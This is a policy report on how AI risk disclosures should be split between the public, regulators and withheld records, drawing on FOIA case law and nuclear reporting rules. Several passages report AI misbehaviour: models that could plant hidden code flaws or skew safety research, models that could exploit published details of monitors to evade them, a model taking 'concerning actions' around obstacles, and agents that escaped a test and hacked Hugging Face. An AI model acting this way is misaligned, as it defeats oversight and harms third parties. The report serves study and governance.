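# What Frontier AI Developers Should Disclose to the Public and What Only to Regulators

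## The question and the three tiers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They know much about their models that outsiders don't, such as how well a model does on dangerous tasks, how often it misbehaves, and what the company's filters miss. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to disclose some of this in writing, part of it to the public and part only to officials. Developers also publish much that no law requires, and they keep the rest private.

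The hard part is deciding which information goes where. The public needs enough information to avoid taking safety claims on trust, but publishing too much may give an attacker or a rival a working method. Regulators of nuclear plants and chemical factories have been sorting records this way for decades, and AI regulators have only just started.

### One risk assessment, part by part

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of about sixty pages for a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily, but only a small group of outside customers had access. The assessment deals with one kind of danger, that the model might on its own initiative tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it. For example, it could slip a hidden flaw into code or skew the results of safety research.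 Who should read each part of such a document?

The case for publishing the conclusion is easy to make. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Attackers gain little from knowing this, and it is hard to think of anyone who should not know it.

Test scores are nearly as easy. They let outsiders see when a model has made a jump in some worrying skill, and developers already publish many of them. Publishing the test questions is riskier. Questions that anyone can download tend to end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then only mean that the model has seen the answers. If the test is about biological weapons, the questions and marking scheme could themselves be dangerous. One alternative is to publish the method. Anthropic searched its training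 environments (the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards) for any that might teach a model to seek power. It published the two properties it had looked for and reported that no environment scored highly on them. Readers can dispute those criteria without seeing the practice tasks, though checking the search itself would require inside access.

The safeguards also have known weaknesses. Anthropic checks its training environments for ways to collect the reward by cheating, but it wrote that this check had missed some bad environments and that it had not quantified how well the check works. At that level of detail, the weakness is worth knowing about and hard to exploit. A list of the exact tricks that get past the check would be closer to instructions. Human attackers could use such details to evade the safeguards, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*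 (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, could do the same.

The last part is the security around the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the file has the model without the filters the company runs around it. The public can reasonably ask how seriously a company takes this security, but hardly needs a detailed plan of the defenses. The contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report, a broader document from February 2026, shows a public section on weight security, with an overview and some notable controls. The entry just before it reads only "Appendix redacted", so a reader cannot tell even the appendix's subject.

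Anthropic said it removed text from the April assessment that would raise the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Some removals are awkwardly placed, including one in an argument for Mythos Preview's safety. The argument is that earlier Claude models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals, and that Anthropic built this one in much the same way in the respects that matter most. Anthropic conceded that this argument carries less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger, but concluded that it still holds. A footnote to that conclusion marks content removed to protect intellectual property, so the public must take part of the reasoning on trust.

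### Three tiers and a fourth audience

Disclosure rules can put a piece of information in one of three tiers. Anyone may read information in the public tier. Developers give information in the confidential-to-government tier to a public authority, which must not pass it on to the public. Developers need not give information in the withheld tier to either the public or the authority, though they may volunteer it. The tiers apply to pieces of information at some level of detail, so a single document can contain information from all three.

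External reviewers are a fourth audience. They are outside organisations that receive non-public material so that they can check a developer's claims. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has done the most visible work of this kind. Reviewers cut across the tiers because they may read material that no regulator has seen and then write about it in public.

How much outside reviewers can publish depends on the terms they agree with the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted anything they wrote, but it redacted nothing. About two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding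 up Anthropic's own research, based on much deeper access. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know this only because METR had kept the right to announce it. Redaction is not always this heavy. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes.

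### What there is to sort

Seven kinds of information come up repeatedly in arguments about disclosure. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. Frameworks mostly describe procedures, and California requires large developers to post theirs online. Evaluation results show what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. For instance, in its system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named the hacking tests it ran and reported that the model clearly beat Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Incidents are cases where something went wrong. If an incident meets a statute's definition of a critical safety incident, the developer must report it to the state. Charnock and colleagues note that California's deadline is fifteen days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent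 risk of death or serious injury.

Internal use is what a developer does with its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. It is the least visible of the seven because customers and outside testers can use an unreleased model only if the company arranges it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers one such model, which it calls only Model 2. Charnock and colleagues want developers to say which tasks such models perform, whether they run without human steering for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. The answers might embarrass a developer, but it could give most of them in approximate form without revealing a trade secret.

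The other three are more sensitive. Security measures include monitoring models inside the company as well as protecting the weights. Training methods are the techniques used to build the model, and they would be valuable to rivals. The weights are the model itself. Some companies let anyone download theirs, but there is little reason for a disclosure rule to cover the weights of a developer that does not.

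### What each reader can do

Customers can decline to buy a model or limit what it can access. In April, Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview sometimes takes "concerning actions" to work around obstacles in a task. That warning helps firms decide how much of their network to open to the model.

Researchers can tell whether the reasoning holds up. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He needed inside access to do this. Outside checking of published work seems to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. This is only a rough indication, because the sample was small and one person did the coding.

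Journalists read documents that almost nobody else will read, and publicize what they find. The August Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Most coverage led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focused instead on the fourth section, where Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against biological weapons. A regulator with a confidential copy might have noticed the same gap, but would not have publicized it.

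Legislators can change the law, but only in response to problems they have heard about. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In a letter to the British minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether the government was considering new ones. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about three incidents of its own that the company had acknowledged after reviewing 141,006 runs. The office asked whether there had been others and whether Anthropic had told any government body, affected party or the public.

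Emergency services need to know quickly what is happening, where, and whom to call, but little else. This is one reason California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. Regulators work more slowly, but they are the only ones on this list who can compare confidential reports from several companies, ask follow-up questions and penalise a false answer. They can also file the reports and do nothing, and if there is no public version, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the regulators have acted.

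### Four reasons for secrecy

Developers and officials give four reasons for keeping information from the public: misuse, theft, commercial value and candour. These reasons support different tiers, so it is a mistake to group them under words like "sensitive", as people tend to do.

Misuse is the worry that a reader will use the information to do harm with a model or get past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish descriptions of how a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training, which generally reveal no specific vulnerability, from details of a particular monitor or filter, which might. This risk is a good reason to keep such details from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from a regulator, who is unlikely to misuse them and may be able to get the vulnerability fixed. The misuse concern therefore supports putting these details in the confidential-to-government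 tier.

The risk of theft concerns the weights and the systems that guard them. Giving the government copies adds to this risk, since every office that stores a network plan is another place to steal it from. This is a reason to put the weights, passwords and detailed network layouts in the withheld tier. Inspectors can still visit and look without taking copies.

Disclosing commercially valuable information is risky because competitors could use it. A sudden shift of computing power towards internal research, for example, could reveal a developer's strategy or alert competitors to a new training run long before release. Anthropic said it redacted METR's study to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is partly a safety argument too, if one thinks the race is already too fast. A regulator that must keep the information secret does not compete with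 developers, so commercial value alone can justify placing information in the confidential-to-government tier but not in the withheld tier.

The argument from candour is that people write more honestly when the public will not read the result. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, for fear of what they would have to disclose. They suggest that a confidential review can be more open. This is plausible, but of the four arguments it is the easiest to confuse with a wish to avoid embarrassment. It also has no obvious limit, since a company that fears a fine may be less frank with a regulator than with a newspaper. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would put bad news in the withheld tier, beyond any oversight. Anthropic's public admission of errors in April is some evidence that developers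 can be candid in public, at least about errors they consider minor.

Real redaction policies do not separate these reasons. In its July 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, and adds that there may be others. "Public safety" covers any information that someone could exploit to cause harm, including through misuse or theft, so a reader who sees the label cannot tell whether the passage would be safe to share with a regulator. Researchers have proposed finer schemes, such as a public summary with a fuller confidential report (Charnock and colleagues) or a four-level scale for safety research (Navaie).

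### Legal secrecy, and too much of it

A company that withholds information may simply be using its right to do so, which it has unless a statute or a court requires disclosure. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's study. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepted METR's findings, including that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White wrote that Anthropic was "not able" to provide the material, but the letter cites commercial sensitivity and no law that forbids sharing,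 so Anthropic had chosen not to provide it.

An authority's duty of confidence is separate, and it binds the recipient. A statute may forbid officials to pass on a company's information, while the company remains free to publish it at any time. Byrne (2026), in a reply also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, relied on this distinction. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that the company could still give it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. The argument seems logically sound, but a company may fairly ask what holds the recipient to the promise. An offer in a letter is weaker than a statute with penalties for officials who leak.

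Formal classification is an authorised official's decision that disclosing certain government-controlled information would damage national security. A company cannot classify its own trade secrets, and giving them to a regulator does not make them classified. Classification can prohibit a company from disclosing information it would willingly share, whereas the right not to disclose leaves that choice to the company.

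Officials and companies can both keep too much secret. Overclassification is when officials keep information secret that does not meet the legal test for secrecy, or keep it secret for too long. The term comes from classified documents, but officials can do the same with a regulator's confidential files. They have an incentive to do so, because a leak can end an official's career and an unnecessary secret rarely does. Overclaiming is when a company marks or redacts information as secret on a legal ground that does not apply. One motive is to hide something embarrassing by calling it a trade secret.

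By that definition, Anthropic's redactions to METR's study may be excessive but are not overclaiming, because Anthropic made them under an agreement with METR and no statutory test applied. The same redactions could be overclaiming in a document that a developer must publish under the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, which permit redaction on stated grounds. A member of the public cannot tell the two cases apart. Anthropic says it will disclose every redaction in its public risk reports and aim to give a brief justification, but warns that in many cases this will be "very high-level", and a reader cannot test a label like "intellectual property protection".

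## The Freedom of Information Act and company secrets

In the United States, someone who doubts a label like that can sometimes challenge it in court. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which took effect in 1967, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless it can show that one of the Act's nine exemptions applies. FOIA is the main way the public might get to read a document that a company has given to a federal agency.

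### From request to lawsuit

*Evans Law PLLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), decided by a federal judge in Colorado, went through nearly every step of the FOIA process. In November 2020 a law firm asked the Justice Department for records of any ties between Hunter or James Biden and China, Russia or Ukraine. Requesters need not give a reason, but they must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of rulings, includes the case of a man who lost after asking the Postal Service for "every piece of information about any service ever offered".

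The law then requires staff to make a reasonable search, though not a perfect one. The Justice Department's staff picked the offices most likely to have the records, ran keyword searches, and ignored anything created after 21 January 2021, the day the search began. The judge accepted that cut-off.

Next, staff decide what to withhold and under which exemption. Under the segregation rule, they must still release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Sometimes they refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, as the Justice Department did here in 2022 before reversing its position.

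A requester who disagrees with an agency's response first appeals within the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, explains in its reply letters how to appeal and where to ask for mediation. A requester who skips the appeal can lose in court. In January 2026, a judge ruled against a requester that had neither appealed nor narrowed its request.

The requester can then sue. The judge reviews the refusal afresh and the agency has to justify it, but the requester must argue about records that only the agency has read. Courts have two remedies for this. One is the Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, in which the agency describes each withheld record and the exemption it claims. The other is for the judge to read the records in private, though courts don't do this routinely. Private review can reveal that an exemption doesn't apply. FOIA Advisor reports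 that in March 2026 a judge accepted most of the Department of Veterans Affairs' claims of attorney-client privilege over records about gun background checks, then read the documents and found two that contained no confidential exchange with a lawyer.

The Colorado ruling came more than five years after the request, and by then the dispute had narrowed to nineteen pages. The judge upheld most of the redactions but rejected a claim of lawyers' privilege over a chart that officials had prepared for a presidential transition. Delays like this reward agencies and companies that overclaim, because even a weak exemption claim can keep records secret for several years. The 2026 lawsuit over the federal government's testing of AI models will follow the same procedure. Requesters who win can recover legal fees (one journalist got $36,973.65 in February), but the official who made the bad claim doesn't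 pay them. Companies can also sue to stop an agency from releasing their documents, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit.

### Records the government never had

FOIA covers only records that an agency holds. The NRC (2019) told someone seeking reports by a nuclear industry body that it could not find thirteen of them, and that its agreement with that body did not give it access to such reports. The NRC needed no exemption for those thirteen because it had nothing to withhold. FOIA Advisor lists a similar ruling from January 2026 that the Education Department did not have to produce loan records it no longer possessed.

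The Act does not give the public access to the withheld tier. Nobody can use it to get the unredacted version of METR's study from Anthropic, because a private company is not an agency. Giving the study to Congress would not make it requestable either, because the Act excludes the whole legislative branch. A judge ruled in January 2026 that this exclusion covers even the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. If inspectors read a security plan on a company's premises without taking a copy, the public can request the inspectors' notes but not the plan. Rules about what companies must submit to agencies therefore also limit what the public can request.

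### Four exemptions and the harm test

Until 2016, an agency could generally refuse a request just by showing that a record fit an exemption. Congress then added the foreseeable harm test, which allows an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. How much the test adds to the agency's burden depends on the exemption.

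Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The harm test changes little here, because officials are supposed to classify a record only if they expect its release to damage national security. In April 2026 a judge let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to put foreign companies on an export-restrictions list, after officials explained that release would reveal, among other things, the targets of foreign intelligence collection. Officials can classify a record even after someone has asked for it. A requester challenged that practice this year and lost.

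Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute keeps secret. The statute must either leave officials no discretion or set criteria for what to withhold, and if Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite the exemption. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, gives the Atomic Energy Act as an example of a law that sets criteria. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists dozens of other qualifying statutes, including ones that protect merger filings and the locations of caves. The harm test doesn't apply to Exemption 3, on the theory that Congress has already weighed the harm.

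That makes Exemption 3 the strongest protection available to a company. The agency only has to show that the statute qualifies and that the record falls within it. Officials still misapply the exemption. In January 2026 a judge found that the immigration service had applied it "indiscriminately" to applications for trafficking-victim visas, even though the statute did not cover applications that the service had finally denied.

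Exemption 5 protects the government's own internal papers, including staff advice given before a decision and communications with government lawyers. It would not normally cover a company's report to a regulator, but it could cover the memo in which the regulator's staff explain why they found the report unconvincing, and that memo may be more interesting than the report. The harm test matters most for this exemption, but judges apply it unevenly. In February one judge ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to release deliberative records about distracted driving because the agency had offered only boilerplate about harm, and refused to give it another chance to explain. A month later another judge upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's use of the same exemption without requiring a separate finding of harm.

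Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that comes from a person (which includes a company) and is "privileged or confidential". The trade secret category is fairly narrow. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) reports that courts had protected manufacturing and design information but not general facts about a product's performance. By analogy, a training method looks like a trade secret and a test score does not, though the score might still count as confidential commercial information. Courts have disagreed for fifty years about what "confidential" means.

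### Critical Mass: the price of frank reports

From 1974, most courts used a test from a case called *National Parks*. To treat commercial information as confidential, an agency had to show that releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear campaign group, faced this test when it asked the NRC for safety reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body. The reports drew on candid comments from nuclear plant employees. The institute gave them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition of secrecy. In one letter refusing to release such reports, the NRC argued that publication would impair its ability to get necessary information from the institute again.

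The courts spent years trying to determine whether that was true. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990), a district court decision, recounts that the appeals court had agreed that the reports met every condition for secrecy but one. It sent the case back for a finding on whether disclosure would keep the NRC from getting reports of the same quality or make its regulation less effective. The district court sided with the NRC. According to a student brief, CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the appeals judges rejected the district court's reasoning and asked for more findings on quality. Then the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took over the case.

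In August 1992 the full court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four and dropped the factual question. The majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that the law compels a company to hand over, but no longer required anyone to show harm for information that a company volunteers. Volunteered information is confidential if the company "would not customarily release" it to the public (as quoted by a New York court in *Nadler v. FDIC*, 1995).

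The reason for the split is the need for candour. If the NRC published the reports, employees would stop speaking frankly or the institute would stop sending reports, and the NRC could not use the law to compel the same frankness. The public would see one set of reports, but after that neither the public nor the regulator would get anything as good. The majority also held that the institute had a private interest in keeping the reports confidential.

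According to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s abstract of *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the dissenters objected that the new rule departed from precedent, went against the Act's main purpose of disclosure, and ignored what the information was about. The last objection seems the most serious in practice, because a categorical rule treats evidence about the safety of a nuclear plant the same way as a supplier's price list.

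The court never defined "required" and "voluntary", as guidance from the Department of Justice points out, and it was unclear how to treat, for example, a firm that chooses to bid for a government contract and must then file paperwork. An AI developer that joins a voluntary testing programme with compulsory reports would raise the same question. The rule may also lead an agency to request a report it could compel, because a volunteered report is easier to keep from the public.

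### Argus Leader: confidential without harm

The Supreme Court largely settled the meaning of "confidential" in a case brought by the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper that had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in from food stamps. The newspaper won in the lower courts and the government stopped contesting the case, but the Food Marketing Institute, a supermarket trade association, pursued the appeal.

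In June 2019 the Court ruled six to three for the supermarkets. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm. A compelled report now gets roughly the protection that *Critical Mass* had reserved for a voluntary one, a big change for any regime built on compulsory reporting.

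Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in part. According to Fenster in *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption*, Breyer argued that dropping the harm requirement went against the Act's purpose of broad disclosure. He feared that the public would lose information for reasons "no better than convenience", according to the Jackson Free Press, which quoted his opinion. He wanted agencies to show at least "genuine harm" to the owner's business.

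The Court's words "at least" left open whether information can be confidential if the government didn't promise to keep it secret. Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No Assurance of Confidentiality Required* (2021), a law firm's note, found that several courts had since ruled that it can. If those courts are right, an agency can't make a report public just by declining to promise secrecy.

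Harm still matters for newer requests, however, because the foreseeable harm test applies to them. The test played no part in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had filed its request before 2016. For Exemption 4, several courts now read the test as requiring "genuine harm" to the submitter's economic or business interests. The phrase comes from Breyer, who argued unsuccessfully in *Argus Leader* for a similar requirement within Exemption 4 itself.

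A March 2026 ruling applied the two tests together, in what may be the closest FOIA has come to an AI incident case. The *Washington Post* wanted NHTSA's data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which manufacturers must report. According to FOIA Advisor's summary, the judge let NHTSA withhold Tesla's software version and narrative fields because Tesla had supplied evidence of how it treats that information. NHTSA's history of routinely granting Tesla's requests for confidentiality also helped. But the judge found that the agency had wrongly redacted the other manufacturers' information. Their requests for confidential treatment, and the agency's decisions to grant them, were not enough without evidence of how each company treats its own data.

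The judge also refused to approve the redactions about where and when Tesla's system is designed to operate, because the two sides still disagreed about whether releasing that information would cause harm. So marking a document confidential doesn't prove that its contents were kept private, and neither does an industry's general practice. On the same day, another judge rejected an Exemption 4 claim by the National Cancer Institute because its witness had not explained how they knew a medical journal's privacy practices. But a company that keeps its information secret and documents how it does so will pass the first test easily, and *Argus Leader* gives every company a reason to do both.

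### Does candour matter when reporting is compulsory?

The candour argument was built for volunteered reports. The simple version fails when the law requires a report, because the company can't legally stop sending it. The courts' version of the harm test has a similar problem. In the *Post* case, the judge described the relevant harm as damage to the submitter that would dissuade others from "submitting similar information to the government". It's hard to see how this could dissuade anyone from filing a crash report the law requires, unless they are willing to break the law.

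Confidentiality can still improve the quality of required reports. A statute can require a report within fifteen days, but it can't ensure that the company explains carefully what went wrong. If the company expects newspapers to publish its explanation, it will have its lawyers write it. It may also define reportable incidents as narrowly as it can and stop mentioning near misses. These effects are plausible, and the appeals court kept asking about them in *Critical Mass* before the full court's decision made an answer unnecessary.

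But regulators have other ways to get good information, such as follow-up questions, inspections, whistleblower protections and fines for misleading answers. They have fewer of these tools for volunteered reports, so the argument for confidentiality is stronger there. It is also much stronger for the parts of a report that depend on frankness, such as an engineer's account of a colleague's mistake, than for the date, type and severity of an incident.

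A January 2026 ruling in *Leopold v. DOJ* draws a similar line. A journalist requested a monitor's report on money-laundering controls at the bank HSBC, which the Justice Department withheld under Exemption 8, the exemption for bank supervision. The judge accepted that publication might make employees less candid, but thought redactions could address that concern without withholding the whole report. The judge allowed the department to withhold all of it because foreign regulators gave sworn evidence that releasing even a redacted version would make them less willing to cooperate in future. Washington can't compel them to cooperate, but they wanted the report kept secret and were predicting their own behaviour. Such a claim is difficult to test, so a court that accepts it does so largely on trust.

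### Whole documents or parts of them

The HSBC ruling also left the whole report secret, an outcome the segregation rule is supposed to make rare. In practice, judges presume that agencies have followed the rule. In March 2026 one judge did so for an Air Force video even after agreeing that the agency had not properly described which portions were exempt. The rule also has exceptions. Most appeals courts to consider the question have held that an agency need not separate out the facts in a document that is entirely lawyers' work product.

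Exemption 3 may be a much larger exception. In the export-restrictions case from April 2026, the judge repeated an earlier view that, since the 2016 amendments, agencies need not segregate records that they properly withhold under Exemption 3. The text gives this view some support, because the amendments told agencies to take reasonable steps to release the non-exempt parts of records but added that nothing in that paragraph requires disclosure of information exempt under Exemption 3. But the older segregation rule is in a different subsection, makes no exception for Exemption 3, and is still in force. The judge also found that the Commerce Department had adequately reviewed the records for releasable parts, so the outcome did not depend on this question.

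Eleven days earlier, the Colorado judge in *Evans Law* had taken the more traditional approach. The law firm argued that payment amounts in the Bidens' records could be separated from protected tax information, and the judge considered that argument rather than treating Exemption 3 as settling the matter. The judge contrasted the case with one from 2010, in which an appeals court had faulted the tax authorities for not explaining why they couldn't redact the protected parts and release the rest. In *Evans Law*, the judge upheld the redactions because the government had described what each one covered and the judge had checked the unredacted pages.

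Secrecy statutes can also cover company documents in bulk. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Exemption 3 protected nearly all of a set of records that Volkswagen had given prosecutors under a grand jury subpoena about its emissions fraud. The court reasoned that releasing them would expose the scope and direction of the investigation. It rejected the approach of a lower court, which had asked whether the documents themselves revealed anything about the grand jury.

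How much the public can learn from AI developers' risk reports could therefore depend on a few words in a future federal statute. If Congress required developers to submit these reports and made "any report" confidential, an agency could argue that it need not release any part of them, even the harmless parts. The public could still request the rest of a report if Congress protected only the parts that reveal a trade secret or a security weakness.

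## Nuclear power plants: public event reports and secret security findings

Congress came close to that second approach with the nuclear industry. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1980, keeps secret the details of how a plant protects its nuclear material and vital equipment, but not whole reports about the plant. US reactor operators work with all three tiers. The public can read about most of their mishaps, and the NRC sees their security plans but can't publish them. The industry also grades its own plants, and those documents mostly stay within the industry.

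### What the public can read

When something goes wrong at a reactor, the operator's first report to the NRC is a phone call. The deadlines are in *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, 10 CFR 50.72). An operator that declares an emergency must tell the NRC immediately after it tells state or local agencies, and within an hour of the declaration. It has four hours to report an unplanned automatic shutdown, or an event about which it plans to issue a news release. It has eight hours if the plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, or if a person contaminated with radioactive material needs to go to hospital. While the event continues, the operator must also report any plant behaviour it doesn't understand.

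For many of these events, the operator must also send a written "licensee event report" within 60 days of discovering the problem. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) requires an account that is clear to a reader who knows commercial reactors but not this particular plant. The operator must explain the cause of each equipment failure or staff error, if known, and give the manufacturer and model number of every part that failed. It must also assess how serious the event was, list similar past events at the plant, describe what it will do to prevent a repeat, and name someone who can answer questions.

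Operators must also report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. They usually don't have to report a single broken component if a backup in the same system was working.

The NRC publishes the reports, and neither rule requires the operator to publish anything. The NRC posts the early notifications online, and its *Event Report Guidelines* list licensee event reports among the records it releases to the public. Another of its rules, 10 CFR 2.390, makes correspondence about a plant's licence public unless an exemption applies.

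The WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the uranium industry, lists two early NRC notices about a June 2004 accident involving a truck carrying packages for nuclear fuel. On 8 June, the NRC relayed the fuel company's report that the accident had injured both drivers but did not appear to have damaged the overturned container. By 14 June, the shipment was back in Wilmington. The company had looked at the packages visible through the container's open top and doors, found no significant damage, and planned to unload and inspect all of them. Readers could tell what the company had and hadn't checked, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use any of this.

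In 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abolish all immediate notifications of non-emergency events. An NRC staff paper proposed dropping only some of them, including ones that matter little to safety or that the agency can track in other ways. In September 2026 the NRC proposed new changes to these notifications as part of a wider overhaul, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

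Some cuts would matter little to the public, because a written report would still arrive within 60 days. But the list of events that need a written report doesn't include a contaminated person going to hospital, a plant losing much of its ability to communicate in an emergency, or an event that merely prompts a news release. Without the early notification, the public might never get a report on some of these. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also recognised a use for reports beyond engineering. Its rule *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) trimmed event reporting but kept reports that the agency might need to "respond to heightened public concern".

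### What only the NRC can read

Section 147, published in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the official edition of that part of the US Code, requires the NRC to prohibit the disclosure of Safeguards Information. Information qualifies only if it "specifically identifies" a plant's detailed security measures, its procedures for keeping track of nuclear material, or the location of certain equipment vital to safety. The NRC must also have reason to expect that disclosure would do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. A map of guard posts would presumably qualify, but a statement that a plant had failed a security inspection probably wouldn't, since it contains no detailed measures.

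The ban applies to everyone, including the plant and any journalist who obtains the map, so it is much broader than an ordinary regulator's duty to keep information confidential.

Congress limited this power. The NRC must apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect public health and safety or national security. It can't use the power to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments, or to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress. Courts can review its decisions as they would a FOIA refusal. Whenever the NRC issues a secrecy rule or order under the section, it must tell Congress what type of information it wants to protect and why less restrictive measures wouldn't be enough.

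As a further check, section 147 used to require the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on how it had applied each of these rules and orders. That requirement ended on 15 May 2000 under a law that terminated many regular reports to Congress. By contrast, section 148, which gives the Energy Department a similar power over unclassified information about its nuclear weapons programmes, requires a quarterly report for any interested person who asks. The NRC lost its only routine duty to account for its use of section 147 sixteen months before the attacks of September 2001, after which it started keeping much more information secret.

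Security information that doesn't meet the section 147 test can still be kept secret under 10 CFR 2.390. That rule treats letters and reports about a plant's physical protection as commercial or financial information, which brings them under FOIA's Exemption 4. The label is odd because the concern is sabotage, not competition. The minimum-restrictions requirement doesn't apply to information withheld this way, because Congress attached that requirement only to the power in section 147. The rule is stricter for ordinary business secrets. A company must mark them and justify withholding them in a sworn statement, and the NRC can refuse.

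Secrecy also makes the information harder for the industry itself to use. Safeguards Information isn't formally classified, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long expected plants to treat it almost as if it were. Plants must keep it on computers with no network connection and discuss it by phone only on NRC-approved equipment. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would relax both requirements. The agency now considers them out of line with the actual threat and especially burdensome for companies trying to design security into new reactors from the start.

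### What stays within the industry

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The campaigners in *Critical Mass* tried and failed to get the institute's reports. Roughly every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other plants to watch a plant's employees at work, interview them and give the plant an overall grade. The heads of the other companies hear the grades in private, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The public sees neither the grades nor the evaluations.

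NRC inspectors can read an evaluation at the plant, but they generally don't keep a copy, so the public can't obtain it through FOIA.

The case for keeping these evaluations private to encourage candour is stronger than most, because each operator has a selfish reason to want the others to be frank. A serious accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them. The evaluations also don't replace the public reports. A plant that tells the institute about a failed pump must still tell the NRC, and the public report must explain any human error behind the failure. Mostly opinion stays private, such as whether the managers are any good. It's hard to say how much this secrecy has improved safety, though, because NRC regulation also became much tougher after Three Mile Island.

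### After September 2001

In October 2001 the NRC took its whole website offline, then restored it in stages without documents that it thought could help terrorists. It made a bigger change in August 2004, when it stopped publishing its inspectors' findings on reactor security. Until then, people living near a plant could follow its security record in much the same way as its safety record. The NRC also closed its online document library for another review that autumn.

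The NRC later restored a summary. The public can now read the cover letters of security inspection reports and learn whether a finding was "green", the least serious of four grades, or worse. The NRC doesn't say what the weakness was. This seems a decent compromise, because it warns legislators of a problem without showing attackers how to exploit it. But the public version doesn't distinguish between the three higher grades, and outsiders can't tell whether the NRC chose the right grade.

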